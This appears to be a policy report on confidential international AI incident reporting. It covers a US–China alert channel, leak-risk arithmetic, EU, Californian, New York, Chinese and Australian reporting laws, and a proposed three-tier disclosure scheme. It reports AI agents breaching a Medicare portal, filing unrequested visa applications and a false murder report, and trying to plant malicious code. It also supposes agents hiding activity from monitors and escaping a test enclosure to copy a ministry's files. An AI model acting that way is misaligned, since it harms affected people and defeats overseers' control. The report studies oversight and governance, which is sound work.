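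Many of the states that don't report probably have no secrets to protect. A small country with no high-security laboratory may see no reason to spend staff time on a form, even if it only has to tick a box saying it has nothing to declare. More secrecy would not persuade it to report, but help with the paperwork might. The same would be true of an AI body with a hundred members that have no AI developers. The secretariat could offer a one-page form for states that only use AI systems, and ask for the full form only from states that have the logs to complete it.

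Participation rose while the closed option stayed the same, so the cause must be something other than greater secrecy, such as reminders, training or an easier way to file.

### The channel between the United States and China

China and the United States have agreed to exchange warnings about AI incidents, even though they have strong reasons to keep information from each other. They held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of trade talks in the United States, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Days later, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, both governments announced a bilateral channel for AI incidents.

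The American and Chinese statements differ slightly. The American one refers to "SI incidents", short for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese one refers to "AI incidents" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Neither term's definition is public. According to InfoCom's Greek report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the announcement did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what information each side would share.

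By November the governments had announced few further details. Early that month, Bessent told a meeting that they were still setting up the channel so that either side could promptly warn the other about serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

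Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. But no written statement from the talks contained this agreement, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* from VOA, the American state broadcaster. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi also called for more communication to guard against AI safety risks.

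The second round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, and was meant to work out the details of cooperation. No public account of its results seems to have appeared by the start of December. The channel is therefore an agreement in principle, and it can't yet show whether two rivals will report to each other in confidence.

The Taiwanese report says the channel is for major AI emergencies, which would probably exclude near misses. American experts also expect a narrow scope. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm,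 such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo thought the channel could stay useful when relations were tense, but that whether it lasted would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information.

#### A proposed set of rules

The policy brief on bilateral reporting is more specific than either government. Each would notify the other within 48 hours of a serious incident, through existing secure contact points. An incident would qualify if it caused one of the following:

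- death or serious harm to more than one person;
- economic losses above $200,000;
- a serious breach or disruption of critical infrastructure lasting more than an hour.

The short notice would contain a model card (a standard description of the model), the nature of the failure, whether anyone had contained it, its impact and the next steps. According to the brief, the two countries distrust each other, so reporting would probably be most feasible if it were voluntary, confidential and free of penalties. That is a reasonable guess, but the brief gives no evidence for it.

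A joint working group of developers from both countries would review the reports, which would weaken confidentiality because the companies most interested in each other's secrets would read about each other's failures. Independent engineers would be safer reviewers. The 48-hour deadline also appears to run from the incident, not its discovery. OpenAI could not have met that deadline in the Medicare case, since it learned of the breach only in August, weeks after the agent got in.

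The thresholds would also exclude most of the events that a government could hide. Confidentiality should matter most for near misses, but none of the three thresholds clearly covers the failed attempt to plant malicious code during a British test or the 20 unfinished visa applications that a model sent to the State Department.

#### Governments can't share what they don't know

Triolo said both governments would have to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents before they could agree on a threshold for telling each other about them. The analysis in Delo reaches a similar conclusion and describes what each side lacks.

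No US federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents to the government. The accord that leading companies signed at the White House in September commits them to finding and fixing safety problems, but it does not require them to notify a regulator and sets no deadline. A presidential task force is developing ways to report hacks and other incidents, but it is not a regulator.

China's government has more power over its companies, but it has divided oversight among several agencies, some of which lack technical staff. Many of the best-qualified experts work at private research institutes that cannot demand access to a company's most advanced models or its internal logs. Officials have visited Chinese laboratories to discuss limits on releasing the most capable models. These visits let the government ask questions, but they do not replace a routine duty to report.

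Confidentiality between the two governments cannot fill these gaps. The governments may even find it convenient not to know, because a government that has not asked about an incident can truthfully say it did not know.

The objection is weaker for incidents that a state detects on its own networks. If American cybersecurity agencies found a rogue agent in a power company's systems, they could warn China about it, whoever had built the agent. They would face Carnegie and Carson's dilemma, since the warning might reveal how they had found the agent.

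### Two states, ten or nearly all of them

Each government that joins the body could benefit from the warning in a report, but could also leak the report. If, for illustration, each foreign government that receives a report has a 1% chance of leaking it, independently of the others, then the chance of at least one leak among n such governments is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Arrangement | Foreign governments that read each report | Chance of a leak |
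|---|---|---|
| Two-state channel | 1 | 1% |
| Club of 10 | 9 | 9% |
| Body of 37, like the nuclear system | 36 | 30% |
| All 193 members of the United Nations | 192 | 85% |

In the model of a company's decision, the developer reports a near miss only if the chance of a leak is below about 3.7%. If each foreign government that sees the report has a 1% chance of leaking it, the developer would accept sharing it with three governments but not four.

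But learning also grows with membership. Suppose 10 states send all the reports and the body admits 27 more that only read them. Each report then reaches 36 foreign governments instead of nine. Governments would receive more reports in total than before unless fear of leaks made the 10 states cut their reporting by more than three-quarters.

The measure makes the larger body look better than it is, because reports are not equally valuable. Governments would probably first stop reporting serious faults that nobody else knows of. A government might keep sending harmless reports to 36 others and hold back the one that could have prevented an attack.

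The 1% is also a simplification, because governments differ, and so do their reasons for leaking. A channel between the United States and China would have the fewest readers, but each state's reports would go to its main rival, which has good reason to exploit them even if it never leaks them. A group of ten friendly governments might exchange fuller reports with less fear. A leak would also be easier to trace among ten members than among 193, which should make officials more careful.

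A single break-in could expose every report the body holds, even if it has few members. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on input from 23 experts on how to report security incidents involving AI agents. Their feedback drew attention to data leaks and to attacks on the reporting system itself. A full description of an agent can include its permissions, its memory, the data it can reach and the messages it exchanged with other agents, which would give an attacker useful clues about the organisation that runs it. A two-state hotline can avoid much of this risk by passing on warnings without storing them, but then nobody can search past reports for a common cause.

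Small groups also leave out countries that need the warnings. Australia would not have received a warning about its Medicare portal through a US–China channel or a club limited to countries with leading developers. Singapore's proposed voluntary pilot could include countries that mainly use AI. It could start with a few willing governments, but each new member would add to the number of governments able to read earlier reports. A state that had trusted nine others with an account of a failure at its largest AI company might find 36 reading it a few years later. The founders could prevent that by letting new members see only reports filed after they joined, unless the state that filed an older one agreed to share it.

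## What do national AI laws allow a government to pass on?

A government can send an international secretariat only the reports it receives at home, and only the parts its law allows it to share. At the start of December 2026, the European Union and California required AI developers to report some incidents, and New York's law was about to take effect. The US federal government relied on voluntary reports of AI misbehaviour. Australia had promised a law but had not published a draft.

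| Regime | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | What the public gets | Sending reports abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | No required publication | Allowed to foreign regulators under a confidentiality arrangement |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to national authorities | 2, 10 or 15 days | No required publication | As above |
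| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Yearly anonymised summary from 2027 | Foreign governments not listed as recipients |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers, to a state office | 72 hours | Yearly reports by that office | No clear route |
| US federal practices | Organisations that train or test AI agents, voluntarily | None | Details "as early as feasible", where appropriate | No specific rule |
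| China, cybersecurity measures | Operators of affected networks, to the authorities | 1 to 4 hours for more serious events | No automatic publication | The government decides |
| Australia (proposed) | Frontier AI companies, to the government | "Rapidly" | Undecided | Undecided |

### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable general models. Their providers must report serious incidents and possible fixes to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities. A serious incident is one that leads to any of the following:

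- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Code of Practice, which providers can voluntarily follow to show they comply with the Act, replaces "without undue delay" with fixed deadlines. A provider that signs it has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). It has ten days to report a death and fifteen to report other serious harm. It then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

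These reports should contain much of what an engineer elsewhere would need, including the chain of events and the root cause. They should also describe related patterns, which can include near misses. The AI Office may therefore learn of some near misses, but only those connected to an incident that caused harm.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Providers must normally report a serious incident within 15 days, but within 10 days if someone died and 2 days if critical infrastructure was seriously disrupted. National authorities must immediately notify the Commission of the incidents reported to them. The EU has postponed its main rules for high-risk systems, so Article 55 matters more for now.

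Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires everyone who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, investigations and national security. Authorities must also delete data once they no longer need it for its original purpose. That would complicate an international archive meant to let engineers search old incidents for a common cause.

The Article also lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities of third countries" (countries outside the EU). The exchange must be necessary and covered by "bilateral or multilateral confidentiality arrangements guaranteeing an adequate level of confidentiality". A regulator in Canada or Japan could therefore receive a developer's report under such an arrangement.

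It is doubtful whether the secretariat of an international body could receive confidential information under Article 78, because it is neither a regulator nor part of a third country. EU lawyers might accept it as a messenger between regulators, but the drafters of the body's founding agreement should name the secretariat as a recipient and have the EU confirm that its law allows this. Article 78 also preserves the authorities' existing rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings, which would more easily justify sending a short alert than a full technical report.

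Article 78 limits the disclosure of reported information much more than its use. The AI Office may use a developer's report as grounds for an investigation, as it did after OpenAI told it about the Hugging Face attack. The Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The public can also request the reports under Regulation 1049/2001, which gives people in the EU a right of access to documents the Commission holds, including those it receives from outside. The Commission must refuse if release would undermine public security or international relations. It must also refuse if release would undermine commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. If it is unsure whether to refuse, it consults whoever wrote the document but makes the decision itself.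 It needs the originator's consent only to release formally classified "sensitive documents", so a report that a foreign government merely marks "restricted" might not have that protection.

### California and New York

Law firms disagree about who must report incidents under California's SB 53. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) describes the duty as applying to large frontier developers, while Mayer Brown (2025) applies it to all frontier developers. Mayer Brown's reading matches the statute, which covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The confusion probably comes from the penalties of up to $1 million, which apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

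The law requires reports of four kinds of event, which it calls critical safety incidents:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such deception.

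If nobody has been hurt, only the second and last categories can apply, and the second then requires more than $1 billion in property damage or loss from a single incident. The law would probably not have covered the breach of Australia's Medicare portal unless the agent had also deceived OpenAI's monitors.

SB 53 restricts public access more firmly than EU law does. According to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute, the California Public Records Act does not apply to incident reports, reports from employees, or developers' assessments of the risks of using their own models internally. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised, aggregated summary each year. CalMatters (2025) points out that the summary won't identify the AI models involved.

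California may pass a report to its Legislature, its Governor, appropriate state agencies and the federal government. Before doing so, officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. They do not need the developer's consent. Foreign governments and international organisations are not on the list of recipients, and a cautious state lawyer would treat that list as complete. On that reading, a report could go abroad only through the federal government, unless the developer sent its own copy.

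A government may have little to pass on. An incident report to California needs to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The law does not require logs or an analysis of the cause, so an engineer in another country might be unable to check for the same fault even if California passed on everything it held.

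California might also stop receiving some reports. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services recognise a federal reporting standard that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer could then meet its state duty by following the federal standard, even if that standard did not require reports to California.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Governor Kathy Hochul's announcement of the law, large developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers and publish yearly reports. New York's Freedom of Information Law lets agencies withhold trade secrets and company information whose release would cause substantial competitive injury. This exemption is narrower than California's, which covers the whole report, because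 a company would have to show why each passage was sensitive. Hochul's announcement does not mention sending reports abroad.

### Washington

The White House has called incident reporting a duty, though no law makes it one. Its Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates AI policy, issued a statement after Anthropic told the authorities about several incidents, including the visa applications to the State Department and a false murder report that one of its models sent to Philadelphia police. According to TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*, the Force called notifying those affected and repairing the damage a critical national security responsibility and said it would not tolerate late reports. The statement named no penalty or means of enforcement, as UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* also notes.

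The Force also demanded "immediate and full transparency" from Anthropic towards those affected and the public. That demand offers little reassurance to a developer that hopes for confidential treatment.

On 16 October NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that, under these practices, a developer should notify everyone whose systems its agent compromised, meet any legal duty to report, and then voluntarily tell NIST and the NSA about AI-specific incidents and near misses. Developers should also tell the public where appropriate, "as early as feasible", according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

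The practices cover near misses much better than the laws do. They define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits or human oversight. A near miss is an event that posed a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. However, the practices treat an action as instructed if an attacker caused it, for example by hiding commands in a web page that the agent reads. A hijacked agent could break into a bank's computer systems without causing a control incident, although the break-in would be an AI incident in the broader sense.

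Under the practices, developers should keep model weights, logs and records of the agent's reasoning. The National Law Review article predicts that the new definitions will shape what people suing a company can demand from it. It adds that the document does not address legal privilege, the right to keep certain communications with lawyers out of court. Following the advice will give better evidence to both investigators and people who sue the developer.

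More federal rules may follow. A June executive order called for an AI cybersecurity "clearinghouse", according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). NIST plans to study what information organisations need to share about AI incidents, as MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports. On 12 November the President's AI task force discussed progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

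#### What federal secrecy law covers

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from a federal agency. California's exemption does not bind federal agencies, so if one of them receives a copy of a report that is exempt in California, anyone can request that copy under FOIA.

A US agency could probably refuse to release AI incident reports under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which exempts confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court applied that exemption to information that a company keeps private and gives the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court left open whether the assurance is essential, so an agency that wants AI incident reports would be wise to promise confidentiality in writing before it receives any.

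A separate law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, covers technical signs of an attack and defensive measures that companies share with the government. It exempts this information from public disclosure and largely bars regulators from using it to punish the company that shared it. The Act is the closest thing to a use limit in American cybersecurity law, but it would not clearly cover a developer's account of why its own agent misbehaved. CNA reported in November that the Act was due to expire in December.

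The Trade Secrets Act is the main obstacle to sending reports abroad. Under the Act, a federal employee commits a crime by disclosing a company's trade secrets unless another law authorises it. An official could tell a secretariat that an agent had entered a hospital's network, but would need legal authority or the developer's consent to attach a description of how the developer trains its models.

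American law better protects reports that arrive from other countries. Executive Order 13526, which governs classified information, presumes that disclosing information a foreign government gave in confidence would damage national security. The United States could therefore classify such a report and withhold it under FOIA. But the engineer at an American company who most needed the warning might then lack the clearance to read it.

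### China

China's closest equivalent is a general cybersecurity rule, the National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures, in force since 1 November 2025. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report the more serious incidents, and most other network operators have four. Operators must then report the cause, damage and lessons within 30 days of dealing with the incident.

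The measures offer leniency to operators that took reasonable precautions and reported as required, and they punish more heavily those that concealed an incident with serious consequences. In the model of a company's decision, this reduces the harm a company faces from reporting and raises the penalty for silence, without promising secrecy.

The duty applies to organisations that run networks or provide online services in China, and covers harm to networks, systems and data. It would clearly apply to a Chinese hospital that an AI agent broke into. It is much less clear whether the duty would apply to a Chinese developer whose agent broke into an American hospital, which is the kind of incident other countries would most want to hear about.

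Other Chinese laws restrict what companies and researchers may send abroad. Rules from 2021 forbid people who discover or collect software flaws from giving undisclosed details to any overseas organisation except the product's maker. The Data Security Law, also from 2021, forbids organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign courts or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. A Chinese developer that warned a foreign secretariat directly would be taking a legal risk.

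These rules let the Chinese government decide whether to pass on a report. It can approve a transfer, or send a report itself through the channel it has agreed with the United States. It can also treat a report as a state secret. China's regulations on open government information exclude state secrets from release, and an outsider would have little chance of forcing publication.

### Australia

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review of the Medicare breach, but did not publish the findings behind them. One recommendation is to "consider" mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Acceptance creates no new duty and sets no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).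 The government also announced that frontier AI companies would have to notify it of incidents rapidly and that a new regulator would enforce this with significant penalties. It plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

Since 2024, Australia has given "limited use" protection to cyber incident information that companies voluntarily give to the national cyber coordinator or the Australian Signals Directorate, the cyber intelligence agency. Regulators generally cannot use this information against the company that provided it, although they may obtain the same facts in other ways. The review recommends exploring similar protection for AI developers that report incidents and near misses. A parliamentary committee had separately recommended extending the existing protection to frontier AI companies.

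The government's announcement of the new duties does not mention such protection, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The review also asks officials to consider a criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model's harmful conduct. If Parliament created the offence without the protection, a developer's lawyers would have good reason to advise it to report only what the law required.

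Australia's Freedom of Information Act already has an exemption suitable for reports from other countries. It covers information that a foreign government or an international organisation communicated in confidence. A secretariat could use this exemption by marking every restricted report as sent in confidence.

### Following one report

Suppose a large developer in San Francisco sells a model in Europe. An agent running on the model hides its activity from the developer's monitors, enters a French hospital's network and copies patient records, but nobody is hurt. The developer decides that the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, so the event falls under SB 53.

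| Step | What the law blocks, permits or requires | Could the report become public? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer to Sacramento | Requires a report within 15 days of discovery | Not through a public-records request |
| Sacramento to Washington | Permits it, after officials weigh the risks | Possibly; FOIA applies, but an exemption probably does too |
| Washington to the secretariat | Permits a general account; blocks trade secrets without consent or legal authority | Not from the secretariat, if its founding agreement protects its files |
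| Secretariat to the EU's AI Office | Depends on the body's own rules | Possibly; EU access rules apply to the Commission's copy |
| AI Office to the secretariat | Permits sharing with foreign regulators; unclear for a secretariat | As above, for the AI Office's copy |

The report could most easily stop between California and the federal government, because no law requires California to send it on and the two governments may be on poor terms. The federal government is also free to keep it. Even if both forwarded it promptly, the AI Office would receive only a few sentences and a date.

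By then the AI Office would probably have a better report from the developer. Copying patient records arguably breaches EU data protection rules, which would make the event a serious incident under Article 55. The Code of Practice would require the developer to report it within 5 or 15 days, depending on how the developer classified it, and to report the cause later. The EU would then hold the information that other countries needed, and the main uncertainty would be whether it had the power to share that information with a secretariat.

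The incident could also become public even if every government kept its report confidential. Under EU data protection law, the hospital normally has 72 hours to notify the French data protection authority, and it must tell the patients if the breach puts them at high risk. If the developer is listed on an American stock exchange, it must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that the incident is material to investors. The US Attorney General can delay that disclosure for reasons of national security or public safety. A secretariat could therefore promise confidentiality only for its own copy of the report.

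A report is also harder to keep confidential when more governments receive it. If 36 governments receive a report, a journalist can request it in every one of those countries that has a freedom-of-information act, and only one request has to succeed. Exemptions for information received in confidence would defeat many of these requests, but the developer would have only as much protection as the most open recipient country gives.

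None of the transfers in the table limits how the recipient can use the report. If the report that came through Washington mentioned a late discovery that the developer had left out of its report to Brussels, the AI Office could open an investigation based on the discrepancy. Before sending anything, Washington could ask the EU to promise not to do this. The EU would be unlikely to give up its power to investigate a hospital break-in, but it might agree to a rule like Australia's. Under that rule, the AI Office could not use the shared report as evidence against the developer, but it could still use its own powers to demand the same facts from the developer.

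## What should go into the public summary, the member-only report and the technical annex?

National laws limit what a government can send abroad, but a secretariat still has to decide how to divide the information it receives. Several proposals for AI incident reporting discuss who should receive which information, but none divides a single report into parts for the public, governments and named engineers. Anyone who wants such a scheme has to assemble it from elements of these proposals.

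### What AI proposals say about access

Pustozerova and colleagues come closest to answering this question in their September 2026 paper on security incidents involving AI agents. They suggest that the detail in a report should depend on whether it is for public release, for reproducing the incident or for use in court. An engineer who wants to reproduce a break-in needs the agent's instructions and tool settings, while a court needs proof that nobody has altered the records. But they make this suggestion in a single sentence and don't list which details belong in each version.

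Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish between recording evidence and disclosing it. Investigators may need an agent's complete messages, its reasoning and the access tokens it used, so a developer should keep all of this. Sending it to anyone is riskier than keeping it, and an attacker might even provoke an incident at a company so that a reporting duty forces the company to reveal its secrets. The paper leaves open how much of the recorded evidence belongs in a report.

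In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend "differential disclosure", which means giving different recipients different information. Governments, other developers and independent experts would all receive information about risks, safeguards, incidents and near misses, but only governments would learn how a developer trains its models. A developer that contributed nothing would receive nothing. An incident report would describe the dangerous use and leave out the model's architecture, training methods, data and computing power.

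Kolt and colleagues admit that safety information is hard to separate from commercially valuable information. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is a safeguard that other developers could learn from, but it also makes the model a better product. Their proposal does not include the public among the recipients, and it does not cover reports that one government passes to another.

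*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) considers what the British and American AI safety institutes should tell their foreign government counterparts. Under its proposal, the institutes would share information by default unless it is sensitive or proprietary, or could speed up the development of more capable models or harm national security if leaked. They would withhold information that meets either criterion from the full group, and decide unclear cases one by one.

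Detailed reports of cyber incidents at frontier AI companies are among those to withhold, because a leak could help someone steal a model. Thurnherr thinks the institutes could perhaps share less detailed versions, or share more with a few trusted allies.

The two proposals disagree about who should receive detailed reports on thefts of model weights. Kolt and colleagues would give "complete incident reports" to rival developers and independent experts, while Thurnherr would not, by default, give detailed reports even to friendly governments. Sharing the reports more widely would make another theft less likely if recipients mostly used them to repair their own defences, but not if they mostly leaked them. Dividing the report avoids much of this dispute, because many companies need to know which kind of defence failed but very few need to know exactly how it failed at one company.

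In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry coalition of more than 120 organisations including Nvidia and Cisco, published a draft proposal for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would send the exchange a confidential report within four business days and publish a preliminary factual report within 30 days "when appropriate". An update on repairs would follow within 90 days. Channel Dive adds that the 30-day report is subject to security and legal limits. The exchange could also publish tests and rules for detecting similar attacks, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026).

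SAFE therefore has a confidential level and a public level but none for governments, which could take part only as observers with no control. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations official, objects that the draft gives no role to any international public institution.

Wei and Heim's comparison of nine safety-critical industries is of limited help here because its main text does not divide reports into levels of access. It does describe how local and national systems keep reports of routine events and pass upwards those that are serious or have lessons for a whole industry. This filtering does not determine which parts of a report to share.

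*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) suggests that existing frameworks differ in how much technical detail they require because experts disagree about what incident reports are for.

### Three levels, and material that stays at home

The scheme below combines these proposals with practices from other fields. No government or organisation has proposed it in this form.

| | Public summary | Member-only report | Restricted technical annex |
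|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | Anyone | National contact points, and the regulators, testing institutes and security agencies they authorise | Named engineers and investigators who need it for a repair or a check |
| Contents | Month, type of system, what happened, scale of harm, general cause, state of the repair, number of fields withheld and why | Exact dates, model and version, sequence of events, cause, effects on the victim, lessons | Component and settings at fault, selected log extracts, signs of the same activity elsewhere, a safe test for the fault |
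| Default | Open, unless the reporting state gives a reason from a fixed list | Open to every member | Closed, unless a reader shows a need |
| Permitted use | Any | Preventing and containing incidents, but not as evidence against the developer | Repair, detection and testing; no passing on without the originator's agreement |
| Who assigns material to it | The body's rules, with a check by the secretariat | The body's rules; the reporting state may add more | The reporting state, after hearing the developer and the victim; the secretariat may challenge the choice |

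The most important choice in the table is to set by rule the minimum information every member receives, as the OPCW does for compliance data. A reporting state could move a dangerous detail into the annex but could not use the annex to hide the whole event from other governments. The limit on how the member-only report can be used follows the Australian model.

The technical annex should have readers outside government, because the people who can repair a fault mostly work for companies. More than one company may need to make the repair, since flaws often carry over from one AI system to another. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* points out that whoever finds such a flaw now has to file the same report with every developer concerned. A secretariat could take over that work by sending each developer the test for the fault, but not the first developer's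 logs.

Some material should not go to the secretariat at all:

- model weights, training data and training methods;
- complete logs, including the full record of the agent's reasoning;
- working passwords and access tokens;
- files that the agent copied, and personal data about the victims.

The developer or the national authority would keep all of this. Thurnherr also puts weights and unpublished development details in the group to withhold. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) takes the same view of each company's measures to protect its weights.

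The secretariat would receive a list of the retained material and a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code calculated from the file's contents. If anybody altered the file, the code would no longer match. An investigator could later read the logs at the developer's office, as OPCW inspectors consult plans at a chemical plant, and use the fingerprints to confirm that the logs had not been changed. The investigator could not tell from the fingerprints whether the logs were originally complete.

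For that to work, the holder must keep the material long enough. The EU AI Act requires companies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that six months may be too short when an attacker corrupts an agent gradually and nobody notices until later.

Reports also arrive in stages. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that developers notify a national agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. Developers would report the events leading up to it, its effects and the measures taken so far. A secretariat could send a notice that short to all members at once. The technical annex would usually follow once engineers understood the cause, but it would go out sooner if somebody was already exploiting the weakness. Even the number of people harmed may be unclear at first,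 as *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* notes, so the early versions of all three parts would be provisional.

### An invented incident

Suppose a South Korean developer is testing an unreleased agent in an enclosure, a group of computers that should have no connection to the internet. The agent's task is to find weaknesses in a practice network. On 3 March, a wrong setting in widely used enclosure software lets the agent reach a server at a Portuguese ministry, which it treats as part of the exercise. It copies 400 files about fishing licences, which contain the names and addresses of 60 people.

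The developer notices on 9 March, stops the agent and warns Portugal the next day. The ministry secures its server on 20 March. The maker of the enclosure software expects to release a fix on 14 April. South Korea acts as the reporting state, and Portugal marks the passages about its own server. By early April the three parts might contain the following.

| | Public summary | Member-only report | Restricted technical annex |
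|---|---|---|---|
| Date | March; the developer noticed after six days | Agent got out on 3 March; developer noticed on 9 March and warned Portugal on 10 March | Time of each step the agent took, for comparison with server records |
| Model | An unreleased AI agent under test | Model family and version, the agent's task, the safeguards in force | Tools and permissions the agent had |
| Cause | A wrong setting gave the agent access to the internet | A common type of enclosure software had the wrong setting; the agent took the server for part of its task | Name and version of the software, the setting, a safe test for it |
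| Harm | The agent copied 400 files from a foreign government's server, with personal data on 60 people; no service stopped | The ministry, the type of files, whether anybody else obtained copies | The weakness in the server, and signs that the agent had been there |
| Fix | The server is secure; the developer has paused similar tests; a software repair is on its way | Expected date of the repair, and general advice to developers until then | Temporary settings, and how to check that they work |

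The 400 files, the complete logs and the model would stay where they were. The developer would confirm to Portugal that it had deleted its copies of the files, or hand them over if Portuguese investigators needed them.

If the body adopted SAFE's 30-day limit and counted from discovery, the public summary would be due on 8 April, six days before the repair. The secretariat could publish on time because the summary does not identify the software. With a single report, it would have to wait for the repair or take the risk of identifying the software before then.

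Other developers could not wait for the repair, because their own enclosures might have the same setting. The software's maker knows its customers, so it could help the secretariat choose which engineers could read the annex. Those engineers would need the name of the software and the test, but not the fact that the victim was in Portugal, so the secretariat could send them extracts of the annex.

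The public summary leaves out the developer's name, though readers might guess it.

### When officials close too much

Suppose the South Korean official who prepares the report is unsure which passages are dangerous and puts everything in the annex. The public would then learn only that an AI system caused an incident in March and that the developer has taken appropriate measures. Nobody could tell whether a product or a test had failed. Portuguese citizens would not know to ask why the ministry's server was open, and a developer whose engineers could not read the annex would have no reason to check its own enclosure.

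Researchers already lack this kind of information. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that developers hold the activity logs, system details and tool information missing from public databases. As long as developers keep these internal, outsiders cannot analyse incidents or hold the companies accountable, and the companies have little incentive to share what they find. If an international body published summaries with no useful information, the public would be no better informed than it is now.

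Officials would be tempted to withhold too much, because they could lose their jobs for releasing a dangerous passage but would rarely hear about withholding a harmless one. Companies have their own reasons to encourage caution. Wei and Heim cite research showing that manufacturers have used broad court orders and confidential settlements to hide product defects from the public.

Vague rules make it easier to withhold information. When it was unclear which defect documents American carmakers had to give the road safety regulator, some carmakers answered with misleading language or denied that a defect affected safety. One later recalled its cars for the problems the regulator had identified. Allowing information to be withheld for a reason as broad as "commercial sensitivity" would invite the same behaviour. Specific reasons, such as "describes an unrepaired weakness" or "reveals a training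 method", are easier to check.

The list should also rule out some reasons for withholding information. Executive Order 13526, the American rule on classified information, forbids officials to classify information to hide a violation of the law or an administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment. The ban has not solved the problem. Thomas Kean, who chaired the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, said that three-quarters of the classified material he read should not have been classified. This was his impression, but he had unusually wide access.

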